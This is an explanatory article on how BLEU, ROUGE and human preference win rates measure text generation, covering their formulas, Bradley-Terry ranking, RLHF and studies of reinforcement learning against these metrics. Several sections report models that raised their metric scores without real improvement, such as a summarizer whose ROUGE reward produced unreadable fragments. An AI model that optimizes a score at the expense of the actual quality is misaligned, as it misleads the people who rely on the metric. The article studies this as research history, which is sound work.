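# Human preference win rates and automatic metrics as evidence in text generation

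## What do BLEU, ROUGE and a human preference win rate measure?

In text generation, a program writes text such as a translation, a summary of a news story or an answer to a question. Progress is hard to measure because the same input can have many good outputs. Two competent translators, for example, will rarely write the same sentence. For most of the 2000s and 2010s, researchers worked around this problem with automatic metrics, which are scores that a program computes without a human judge. The best known are BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summarization. Both compare the output with a reference text, which is a translation or summary that a person wrote for the same input.

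Between 2019 and 2022, several prominent studies based their main claims on human preferences rather than automatic metrics. The researchers showed people two outputs for the same input, asked which was better, and reported how often one system won. That share is called the win rate. The people who judge the outputs, usually paid contractors, are called labelers.

BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely a generated text resembles a human-written one. A human preference win rate measures how often a particular group of judges preferred a system's output, and it always depends on the alternatives they were shown. Both kinds of score run from 0 to 100%, so they are easy to compare and to confuse.

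### BLEU

BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002, works with n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. "Going to the beach" is one 4-gram and contains three 2-grams. For each length from one to four, BLEU takes the n-grams in the output and computes the share that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{output}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g \text{count}_{\text{output}}(g)}$$

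The sum runs over every distinct n-gram *g* in the output. The minimum in the numerator caps each n-gram's count at the number of times it appears in the reference, which is called clipping. Without clipping, an output of "the" repeated forty times would have perfect one-word precision against almost any English reference. If there are several references, the cap is the largest count in any one of them.

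Precision on its own favors saying very little, since a two-word output can easily match on both words. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty. If the output has *c* words and the reference *r*, the penalty is 1 when *c* is greater than *r*, and otherwise

$$BP = e^{\,1 - r/c}$$

An output of 80 words against a reference of 100 keeps about 78% of its score. The whole metric is the brevity penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions:

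$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

BLEU uses a geometric mean of n-gram precisions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A decent sentence often shares no 4-gram with its reference, so BLEU is a poor measure of the quality of a single sentence. Researchers therefore add up the n-gram counts over a whole test set before dividing.

### ROUGE, with a worked example

ROUGE is a family of metrics that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. Its original emphasis was recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers, where BLEU's is precision. Later papers mostly report the F1 score, which balances the two. If the output and the reference share *m* n-grams, with the same clipping as in BLEU, then

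$$R = \frac{m}{\text{n-grams in reference}}, \qquad P = \frac{m}{\text{n-grams in output}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score simplifies to 2*m* divided by the sum of the two texts' n-gram totals, where *m* is the number of matching n-grams. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L replaces *m* with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and uses word totals instead of n-gram totals.

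An example shows what kind of summary this arithmetic scores highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes language models that OpenAI trained to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his upcoming first date at the beach. The paper prints his own summary, which serves as the reference, beside summaries from two models of the same size. The "supervised" model learned only by imitating human summaries, while the "human feedback" model was trained further on human judgments.

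With everything in lower case and "I'm" as one word, the reference has 21 words, the supervised summary 25 and the human-feedback summary 28. These are the words that at least one model shares with the reference:

| Word | Reference | Supervised | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| beach, bring, date, do, the (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| going | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| to | 3 | 1 | 2 |
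| what | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| with | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After clipping, the supervised summary has 11 matches, because its extra "a"s and its second "going" don't count. The human-feedback summary also has 11, so both have a recall of 11/21. The human-feedback summary has a lower F1, 22/49 (0.45) compared with 22/46 (0.48), only because it is three words longer.

The human-feedback summary ends with the remark that the writer is nervous and excited, which is what he wrote in his post, but his own summary uses "terrified" instead. ROUGE-1 does not count near-synonyms as matches, so the remark gets no credit for its content and lowers the precision. Without its last two sentences, the human-feedback summary would score 0.476, the same as the other summary to two decimal places.

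The other metrics, on the same three texts, come out like this:

| Metric | Supervised | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-2 (F1) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0 |

ROUGE-2 reverses the order because the human-feedback summary shares four word pairs with the reference and the supervised summary shares three. BLEU gives the human-feedback summary zero because it shares no 4-gram with the reference, which has "going to the beach" where the summary has "cycling to the beach". Small choices in the software also change the scores. For example, a program that splits "I'm" into two words would lower the ROUGE-1 score from 0.45 to 0.44. Stiennon and colleagues report no labeler verdict on this pair, so we don't know which summary people would have preferred. Researchers average such scores over hundreds or thousands of texts, which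 evens out chance differences in wording but doesn't help when outputs are consistently good in ways the references are not.

### The win rate

Informally, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, put it, the win rate of A against B is the percentage of cases in which human annotators prefer A's output, and 50% means that they like the two equally. A fuller definition brings out everything the number depends on. Let *D* be a collection of prompts (the inputs that the models receive), *A* and *B* the two models, and *J* a pool of judges. Then

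$$W(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim A(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim B(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{j \sim J}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{\,j \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y'\}\,\big]$$

Model A's win rate is the long-run share of trials it wins when each trial shows a randomly chosen judge both models' responses to a randomly chosen prompt. The win rate doesn't depend on a reference text unless the researcher uses the reference as one of the two responses being compared.

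Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, use nearly the same expression but combine the judges into a single probability of preference. They point out that a researcher chooses the prompts and the competitors but not the preferences, which come from the setting where they are collected. They also prove that if an evaluation must rise when judges like an output more, and must weight every prompt and output by how often it occurs, the only options are the win rate and versions of it that transform the preference probabilities without changing their order. This is a strong reason to prefer win rates to other summaries of preference data, but it gives no reason to think that the judges notice factual errors.

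In practice, researchers estimate the expectation by averaging over hundreds or thousands of comparisons, usually with one labeler each. Stiennon and colleagues removed one source of randomness by setting the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always produced the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

**The baseline.** A win rate can only be interpreted if the reader knows what the model was compared with. Stiennon and colleagues compared every model with the human-written reference summaries, so a win rate above 50% means that labelers preferred the model's summaries to the references more often than not. How hard that is depends on the dataset. On a collection of news articles, the same labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022)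 instead used one of their own models as the baseline, chosen because its performance was "near the middle of the pack". This is a sensible choice, because every model would beat a very weak baseline nearly every time, making the models hard to tell apart. Changing the baseline can change the win rate considerably. In the same paper, the main model, InstructGPT, won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, the OpenAI language model it was built from, but 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with text that steered it into following instructions.

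Judges sometimes call a comparison a tie, and the win rate depends on how ties are counted. If model A wins 50 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 30, counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 65%. Dropping the ties gives 50 out of 70, or 71%, and giving both models a full win for every tie gives 80 out of 130, or 62%. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists all three methods as standard practice. A researcher could also report only the share of comparisons that A won, 50%, which looks like parity even though A lost only 20. Counting a tie as half a win is the usual convention for language models, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) include it in their definition of a win in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Lee and colleagues avoided ties by having evaluators rank the responses with no ties allowed. This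 didn't work for judging the harmlessness of chatbot replies, because many replies were equally safe, so evaluators instead marked each reply as harmless or harmful on its own.

**Ratings.** That last procedure is a rating, in which the judge scores one output by itself instead of comparing it with another. Stiennon and colleagues used both methods. In comparisons, labelers used a nine-point scale to express how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. In ratings, they scored a single summary from one to seven for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Ratings indicate how good an output is, which comparisons can't show because a model can win every time against very bad outputs and still be bad. However, ratings depend on how strict each labeler is, while a strict labeler and a lenient one can agree perfectly about which of two summaries is better. Stiennon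 and colleagues used ratings for news articles because the summaries they wanted to compare differed about twofold in length, which made direct comparison difficult.

**Sampling error.** If a model wins a share *p* of *n* independent comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A win rate of 61% on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 58% to 64%. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Published error bars differ in what they show. Stiennon and colleagues plot one standard error, whereas Ouyang and colleagues plot 95% intervals, which are about twice as long for the same data. These calculations also assume that the comparisons are independent. If a few labelers or a few prompts supply most of them, the true uncertainty is larger. If the judges have unusual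 tastes, collecting more comparisons from the same pool does not correct for that.

### From pairs to a ranking: the Bradley-Terry model

Win rates come in pairs, and a laboratory with twenty models would need 190 of them. The Bradley-Terry model gets around this by giving each model *i* a single strength $x_i$ and assuming that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{x_i}+e^{x_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_i-x_j)}}$$

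The modeled probability that one system beats another depends only on the difference in their strengths. Ernst Zermelo published the idea in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Chess players know it through the Elo rating system.

The easiest way to use the assumption is to multiply odds. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are about 2.33. Their product is 3.5, so A should beat C about 78% of the time (3.5/4.5). Zhang and Ranganath give this example as a warning, because the judges' actual win rate for A over C may differ from the model's prediction.

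The same method can estimate how two models would compare directly from their win rates against a common baseline. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, summaries from a model trained with human feedback were preferred to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. These rates correspond to odds of 1.56 and 0.75. From their ratio, the formula predicts that the smaller model would win about 67% of direct comparisons, though this doesn't replace running them.

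Real preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry assumption that each model has a single strength. Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, perhaps because judges attend to length in one pairing and accuracy in another. By symmetry, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models equal strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, when the actual rate is 60%. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) objects that ranking language models by such a fit forces incompatible preferences into a single order and may distort the result.

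The formula's other weakness is that it doesn't allow for ties. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, had handled them with the half-win rule. Statisticians have had better-founded options for decades, such as Davidson's 1970 model, which adds one parameter for how common ties are and makes them more likely between models of similar strength. The half-win rule remains in use partly because this obvious replacement has not clearly beaten it. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applied the classic tie models to the Arena data and found errors on ties above 10%. Reducing them required tie parameters that vary from pair to pair. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, which ranks algorithms by their results on datasets, found that Davidson's model fitted its data worse than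 the crude rules did.

### How the competing models learn

Most win rates in this literature compare models that started out identical and were then trained differently. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then goes through a few further training steps.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the training on example outputs that people wrote, such as good summaries or good answers. The model learns to make those examples more probable. Stiennon and colleagues note a weakness in this objective: it doesn't distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from an unimportant one, such as the choice between two synonyms. (Word-overlap metrics have the same blind spot.)

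A *reward model* is a second network that learns to predict human comparisons. Labelers see two outputs *y* for a prompt *x* and pick one, and the reward model *r* learns to give the winner $y_w$ a higher score than the loser $y_l$ by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to individual outputs instead of whole models. A one-point lead in score therefore means a predicted 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring output. To collect comparisons more efficiently, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

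*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The language model writes a complete response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The main studies used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which limits how much any one update can change the language model. RLHF doesn't require PPO, and Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm.

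The *KL penalty* holds the model near its starting point. The name comes from Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With the penalty, the reward for a response is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the fraction compares the probability of the response under the model in training with its probability under the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for it. It keeps the model from settling on one narrow kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model saw in its own training, outside which its scores are unreliable. They set β to 0.05, and their smaller final model ended with a divergence of 18, so it was paying on average 0.9 points of reward for having moved.

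*Best-of-n* skips this last round of training. The model writes *n* outputs, a reward model or other scoring function rates them, and the user sees only the top one. Beirami and colleagues prove that, by the scorer's own judgment, best-of-n beats a single output of the same model at most *n*/(*n*+1) of the time. Intuitively, each of *n*+1 random draws is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n has *n* of them. The maximum is 80% for four draws and about 98% for 64. A human judge who disagrees with the scorer may see much less improvement. Beirami and colleagues also correct a formula that Stiennon and colleagues and many others had used for the divergence of best-of-n from the original model. The formula, log *n* − (*n*−1)/*n*, gives only an upper bound, and the true value can be far lower when the model has few plausible outputs to choose from.

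### Preferences for training and preferences for judging

These studies use human comparisons twice. Labelers first compare outputs to supply data for the reward model, and later compare the finished model's outputs with a baseline's. Only the later comparisons produce a win rate. The two uses are independent in principle, since a researcher can measure the win rate of an SFT model trained without a reward model, or the ROUGE score of a model trained with RLHF.

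Training and evaluation can overlap in practice. If the same people supply the training comparisons and then judge the result, a high win rate may show mainly that the model has learned their particular tastes. To reduce this risk, Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of the training set, and they hired additional labelers who had produced no training data. They also changed the criteria, asking labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The separation was still incomplete, because they used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the SFT model to keep, and the largest SFT model was the baseline for their win rates.

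## Why did BLEU and ROUGE last so long, and how did reinforcement learning look under them?

By 2006, four years after BLEU appeared, researchers had good evidence that it could rank translation systems wrongly. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, complained that conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without printing any example translations. The practice continued for more than another decade. Meanwhile, researchers began to train text generators by reinforcement learning (RL) with BLEU or ROUGE as the reward. The scores usually rose a little, and a few of these researchers also checked whether readers noticed any improvement.

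### Why researchers kept the metrics

Automatic metrics cost almost nothing to run. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) cite an estimate that up to 60% of natural language generation research published between 2012 and 2015 relied on them, and give cost and speed as the reasons. Translation researchers depended on BLEU even more, because they used it to build their systems as well as to test them. Their standard tuning method, minimum error rate training, adjusted a system's settings to maximize its BLEU score on a set of practice sentences. Human judges could not have rescored the same sentences after every adjustment. Even Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended keeping BLEU for tuning, tracking gradual changes to one system and comparing systems of similar design.

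A shared metric also let researchers compare their results with earlier papers without rerunning their systems. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, computed BLEU with the same script as previous work for this reason. But the scores were less comparable than they looked, because different programs can give the same text different BLEU scores. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of evaluation practice, found that 63.6% of the papers using BLEU gave no details of how they computed it.

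Incentives also helped keep BLEU and ROUGE in use. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter recalls, in *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, that most academics knew the metrics predicted real-world quality poorly and did not care. One senior researcher agreed with him that the metrics meant little, but kept using them because they made it easy to publish papers and get grants. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the publication record. Slator, a translation trade publication, reports that Marie, Fujita and Rubino examined 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and identified reliance on BLEU over all other automatic metrics as a major problem.

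### What the critics measured

BLEU checks word order only within runs of up to four words. If two neighboring words in a translation don't appear side by side in any reference, a writer can cut the sentence between them and shuffle the pieces without losing a single match. For a translation of *k* words with *b* matching word pairs, Callison-Burch and colleagues calculate that this allows

$$(k-b)!$$

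orderings with about the same score. Their example has 18 words (counting punctuation) and 10 matching pairs, so there are 8! = 40,320 orderings, most of them nonsense. Words that match nothing can change freely too. The example contains "when" and "taken", which appear in none of the references, and BLEU would be the same if they were "black" and "helicopters".

No real system produces such shuffled sentences, so the argument shows only that BLEU could fail. The same researchers found evidence that it did fail in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation run by NIST, the US standards institute. Human judges gave their best scores to an entry that ranked sixth of seven by BLEU. Across all the entries, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved (R² = 0.14). Without the judges' top-rated entry, it explained 87%. That entry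 was unusual because English speakers had chosen among the machine's alternative phrases and edited the result.

For a fairer test, the researchers compared Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system that they had trained on one sixty-fourth of the available data so that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran's ratings were far better than its BLEU score suggested. BLEU seemed to work only for comparing systems of the same kind.

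Outside translation, the evidence for automatic metrics was worse. Novikova and colleagues tested 21 metrics on 2,460 sentences that three systems had generated from structured facts about restaurants and hotels. Three crowdworkers rated each sentence for informativeness, naturalness and quality. The best correlation between any word-based metric and any of these ratings was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For overall quality, no word-based metric exceeded 0.18. The crowdworkers agreed only moderately (0.45 on a similar scale), which limits how well any metric could have done. The metrics still fell well short of that limit.

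The metrics were more reliable for bad sentences. Their correlations with human ratings ran from 0.3 to 0.5 for sentences that people had rated as uninformative, but barely reached 0.2 for average and good ones. Low ratings made up at most 7% of the data. A metric with this weakness becomes less useful as systems improve, and Stiennon and colleagues later found that ROUGE's agreement with their labelers fell as their summarizers got better.

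The broadest evidence comes from *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018), which examined 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers. Reiter borrowed a standard from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a substitute, such as the amount of virus in the blood, instead of whether patients live longer. A German health institute accepts such substitutes only if they correlate with the real outcome at about 0.7 or more. BLEU mostly met this standard for comparing whole translation systems, but not for judging individual texts or for other kinds of text generation.

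Even in translation, though, BLEU's agreement with human judgment was erratic. At the yearly Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), its correlation with human rankings of German-to-English systems was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English-to-German it was −0.43 in 2009, so BLEU tended to give higher scores to the systems that people ranked lower. A researcher starting a new experiment could not know in advance whether BLEU would match human rankings. Reiter concluded that BLEU was fine for weeding out bad ideas during development but should not be the main evidence in a paper.

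### Human judgments before 2019

Human evaluation was already common in this period. In the NIST exercise, two judges scored every sentence from one to five for fluency and for preserved meaning. WMT, whose methods Koehn (2011) describes, collected human judgments of the competing systems every year. Researchers also put outputs side by side, as Novikova and colleagues did with their sentences for spoken dialogue systems. In summarization, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) describes a test that looks just like a modern win-rate study. For each of 100 articles, three people compared an anonymous pair of summaries and said which was better or that they were equal.

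The difference was how much weight the human results carried. In that paper, the human comparison came after the ROUGE results and served to "ensure robustness" of the training procedure. A typical paper of the time based its claim on a metric, then used human judgments on a much smaller sample to check it.

One prominent exception was Google's 2016 paper. Its best-known claim, that neural translation cut errors by an average of 60% compared with Google's older system, comes from human ratings, although nobody counted errors. The percentages match how much the new system narrowed the gap in average rating between the old system and human translators. For English to French, for example, the old system scored 4.932 on a scale from 0 to 6, the new one 5.295 and human translators 5.496, so the new system closed 64% of the gap.

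Reiter also criticizes the period's human evaluations. Most of them asked crowdworkers to rate texts or choose between them, and Reiter thinks many of these workers cared little about doing the task well. Looking back from 2025, Reiter sees real improvement since 2020 but does not credit preference tests for it. The better human studies now ask subject experts to mark specific mistakes, and the better automatic ones use an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person. Reiter still finds little interest in replication or in measuring what generated text does for its users, and suspects that the companies selling language models treat evaluation as marketing.

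### Google trains on BLEU

Translation models usually learn by supervised training, predicting each word of a reference translation from the source sentence and the reference words before it. This never trains the model to continue from its own mistakes, a problem known as exposure bias. It also trains the model to predict single words, whereas BLEU scores whole outputs. Ordinary gradient training can't optimize BLEU directly, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves its output, and therefore the score, unchanged.

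RL avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each sampled translation. Wu, Schuster and colleagues maximized the expected reward

$$\sum_i \sum_Y P_\theta(Y \mid X_i)\; r(Y, Y_i^*)$$

where $X_i$ is a source sentence, $Y$ ranges over possible translations, $Y_i^*$ is the reference and $P_\theta$ is the model's probability. Unlike in RLHF, the reward *r* involved no labelers and no reward model. It was a formula that compared the output with the reference. BLEU itself behaves badly on single sentences, so the team used a close relative called GLEU, which takes all runs of one to four words, computes precision and recall, and keeps the lower of the two. They first trained the model in the supervised way until it stopped improving. They then continued with a mixture of the two objectives, because keeping some supervised training made the process more stable.

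On English to French, RL raised the average BLEU of a single model from 38.95 to 39.92 (papers usually multiply BLEU by 100). On English to German it gained about 0.4 points on the sentences used for development but slipped from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set. The researchers then combined eight models into an ensemble and asked people fluent in both languages to rate the French translations of 500 sentences:

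| English to French | BLEU | Average human rating (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before RL | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural ensemble after RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | not given | 4.82 |

Wu, Schuster and colleagues write that RL "barely improves the human impression of the translation quality". The average rating actually fell by 0.02, though a difference that small means nothing. They offer three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

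A rough calculation favors the third explanation, that higher BLEU no longer meant higher perceived quality. Between the phrase-based system and the first neural ensemble, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, the extra 0.81 points from RL should have added about 0.14 to the rating. If the difference in rating between two translations of the same sentence has a standard deviation of one point, which seems high for two such similar systems, the standard error over 500 sentences is about 0.045. An improvement of 0.14 would then probably have shown up. The calculation isn't conclusive, because the rate of 0.18 comes from comparing two very different kinds of system, where BLEU is least reliable.

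RL's gain also overlapped with the gain from adjusting how the output was chosen, which took much less computation. With the simplest method of choosing the output, BLEU on the French development sentences was 30.3 before RL and 32.0 after. Correcting for length and penalizing translations that left out part of the source raised these scores to 31.4 and 32.2 at best, so RL's advantage shrank by more than half. The likely reason, which the paper also gives, is that RL had already taught the model to cover the whole sentence.

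The experiment raised doubts about whether RL improved the translations or only their BLEU scores, so Google left RL out of its tests on production data. The models behind the 60% claim had no RL training.

### Readers and the ROUGE reward

In summarization, ROUGE scores and readers' opinions moved in opposite directions. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained models at Salesforce to summarize news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. At each training step, the model wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always picking the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower one. One version of the model learned from this reward alone after its supervised training, and another learned from a mixture of the reward and the supervised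 objective. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| RL and supervised mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

In experiments by Paulus and colleagues, the model with the best ROUGE scores was the least readable by a wide margin. Its summary of a report on the racing driver Jenson Button starts sensibly and ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50. The supervised model's summary of the same article scores 41.58, although it is mostly in sentences, with one stray fragment. Isolated words at the end can pick up extra matches with the reference, and ROUGE doesn't penalize bad grammar. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries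 then almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off in mid-sentence.

The mixed model is better evidence for RL. It beat the supervised model on ROUGE and on both human ratings, although its lead on the ratings was only about 0.3 points out of 10 and the paper gives no margins of error. The supervised part of the objective kept the sentences fluent, much as the KL penalty later did in RLHF.

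The paper's abstract shows that ROUGE counted for more than human evaluation in 2017. It reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 for "our model" and then says human evaluation shows that "our model" produces better summaries. These are two different models, since the score came from the one trained by RL alone, which readers liked least, while the mixed model received the favorable ratings. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* leaves the RL-only scores out of its comparison because that model's summaries were hard to read.

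Other RL summarizers did well with human readers. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combines several rewards, one of which gives more weight to important words, and people found its summaries more relevant and more readable than those of an earlier model by See and colleagues. *Fast Abstractive Summarization* reports the same result against the same model. Because that model was another team's system, neither comparison shows how much of the advantage came from RL. Measuring that would require comparing the same model with and without RL.

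### Does the reward matter at all?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, raised a more basic doubt about whether BLEU gains from RL come from the reward. They trained a German-to-English model by RL with a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

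Their explanation is that RL makes a model more confident in what it already prefers, whatever the reward. Suppose the model gives its favorite next word a probability of 0.9. The algorithm they used, REINFORCE, samples a word and makes it more probable in proportion to the reward. With a constant reward, sampling the favorite raises that word's internal score by an amount proportional to 0.1, and sampling any other word lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.9. These effects cancel on average, since the favorite is sampled nine times as often. But the same context rarely appears more than a few times in a translation model's training, so in most contexts only the favorite is ever sampled and its probability grows. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, and it can raise a model's BLEU score even if the model has learned nothing about translation.

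They also simulated how long RL would take to correct a model that preferred the wrong word. Even with a perfectly accurate reward, the right word became the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second choice. In about half of the contexts in their real model, the right word was not among the top three. On this account, RL could only make small improvements to a model that was already nearly right.

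Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the earlier experiment had left RL little to teach. When they too ran RL on the data that the model had already trained on, the best gain was about half a BLEU point. They then took a model trained on one dataset and used RL to adapt it to another:

| Training on the new dataset | BLEU |
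|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| RL, constant reward | 20.35 |
| RL, BLEU reward, best single-sample version | 24.86 |
| RL, BLEU reward, five samples per sentence | 27.08 |
| Supervised, on reference translations | 29.38 |

The constant reward made the model much more confident but no better, so confidence alone can't explain the gains. I think this answers the claim that the reward is irrelevant, at least when the model has something new to learn. It is a weaker case for using RL with BLEU, because supervised training on the same references did even better. Kiegeland and Kreutzer think RL is promising when there are no reference translations but someone can say how good an output is. The dispute is about whether RL can raise BLEU for the right reasons. Neither side asked human judges, so it doesn't address whether readers benefit.

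### Unstable training and unnoticed gains

One complaint about RL for text generation was that training was unstable, because the algorithm estimates how to change the model from a few sampled outputs and the estimates are noisy. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) called RL methods "highly unstable and inefficient" and tested the usual remedies on three translation tasks. Mixing in the supervised objective helped. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward, a standard way to reduce noise, made almost no difference, which suggested to them that the noise was less severe than people had assumed. With the best settings and the same training data, RL added between 0.46 and 0.75 BLEU points, averaged over at least five runs.

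The other complaint was that readers couldn't see the improvement, and unstable training doesn't explain this. Google's gain on French held up as an average over eight models, but raters saw no difference. Salesforce's RL-only summarizer got the highest ROUGE scores in its study, so its training had worked as intended, but people found its summaries hard to read. More stable training would have helped researchers raise BLEU and ROUGE further, but to please readers they needed a reward that better reflected what readers wanted.

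### A reward learned from human ratings

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) used BLEURT as the reward. Like BLEU, BLEURT compares a translation with a reference, but it is a neural network trained to predict the scores human judges gave at WMT, so it can recognize a paraphrase. For each sentence, the translation model produced ten candidates, BLEURT picked the best and the worst, and training pushed the model's score for the best above its score for the worst. This method is not RL in the strict sense. The team adopted it after a similar method proved unstable with BLEURT, so a better reward did not remove the problem of unstable training.

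BLEURT scores rose for all four language pairs, and BLEU fell for three of them. For those three, crowdworkers compared 50 translations per pair with the original model's, with three workers voting on each. The last column gives the share of translations that the majority thought covered more, or less, of the meaning:

| Into English from | BLEU before | BLEU after | Covered more / less |
|---|---|---|---|
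| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 23% / 12% |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 25% / 18% |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 22% / 20% |

The Japanese result is the most striking. The workers saw almost no difference in coverage or fluency and judged the translations only slightly less faithful to the original meaning (26% better, 29% worse), despite a loss of eight BLEU points, which would normally suggest a much worse system.

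The evidence that BLEURT training improved the translations is weaker. Over all three languages, the new model won on coverage 23% of the time, lost 17%, and tied the rest. On about 150 sentences, that is roughly 35 wins to 26 losses, a gap that could easily arise by chance. On fluency, it won 21% of the time and lost 21%. The workers also judged mainly by comparing the translations with the reference, since few could read the source language.

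Shu and colleagues also trained models with a version of BLEU as the reward, and these did about as well against the original models as the BLEURT-trained ones. They won on coverage 22% to 16%, and on preserving meaning 26% to 16%, a wider margin than BLEURT training achieved. When workers compared the two kinds of trained model directly, the BLEURT-trained models were slightly ahead on meaning, 27% to 23%. The study used too few sentences to establish that a reward learned from human ratings produces better translations than BLEU does.

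## How did the summarization studies of 2019 and 2020 make human comparison the main result?

Summarization researchers found clearer evidence for learned rewards, and found it earlier, than Shu and colleagues did in translation. In September 2019, two teams published summarizers trained on human judgments. A year later, one of those teams, at OpenAI, published the study by Stiennon and colleagues, whose headline claim is a win rate. In that year, human evaluation in this line of work grew from a test on a few dozen articles into the main result. It also failed badly once, and the 2020 study was largely an attempt to fix that failure.

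### A reward learned from 2,500 ratings

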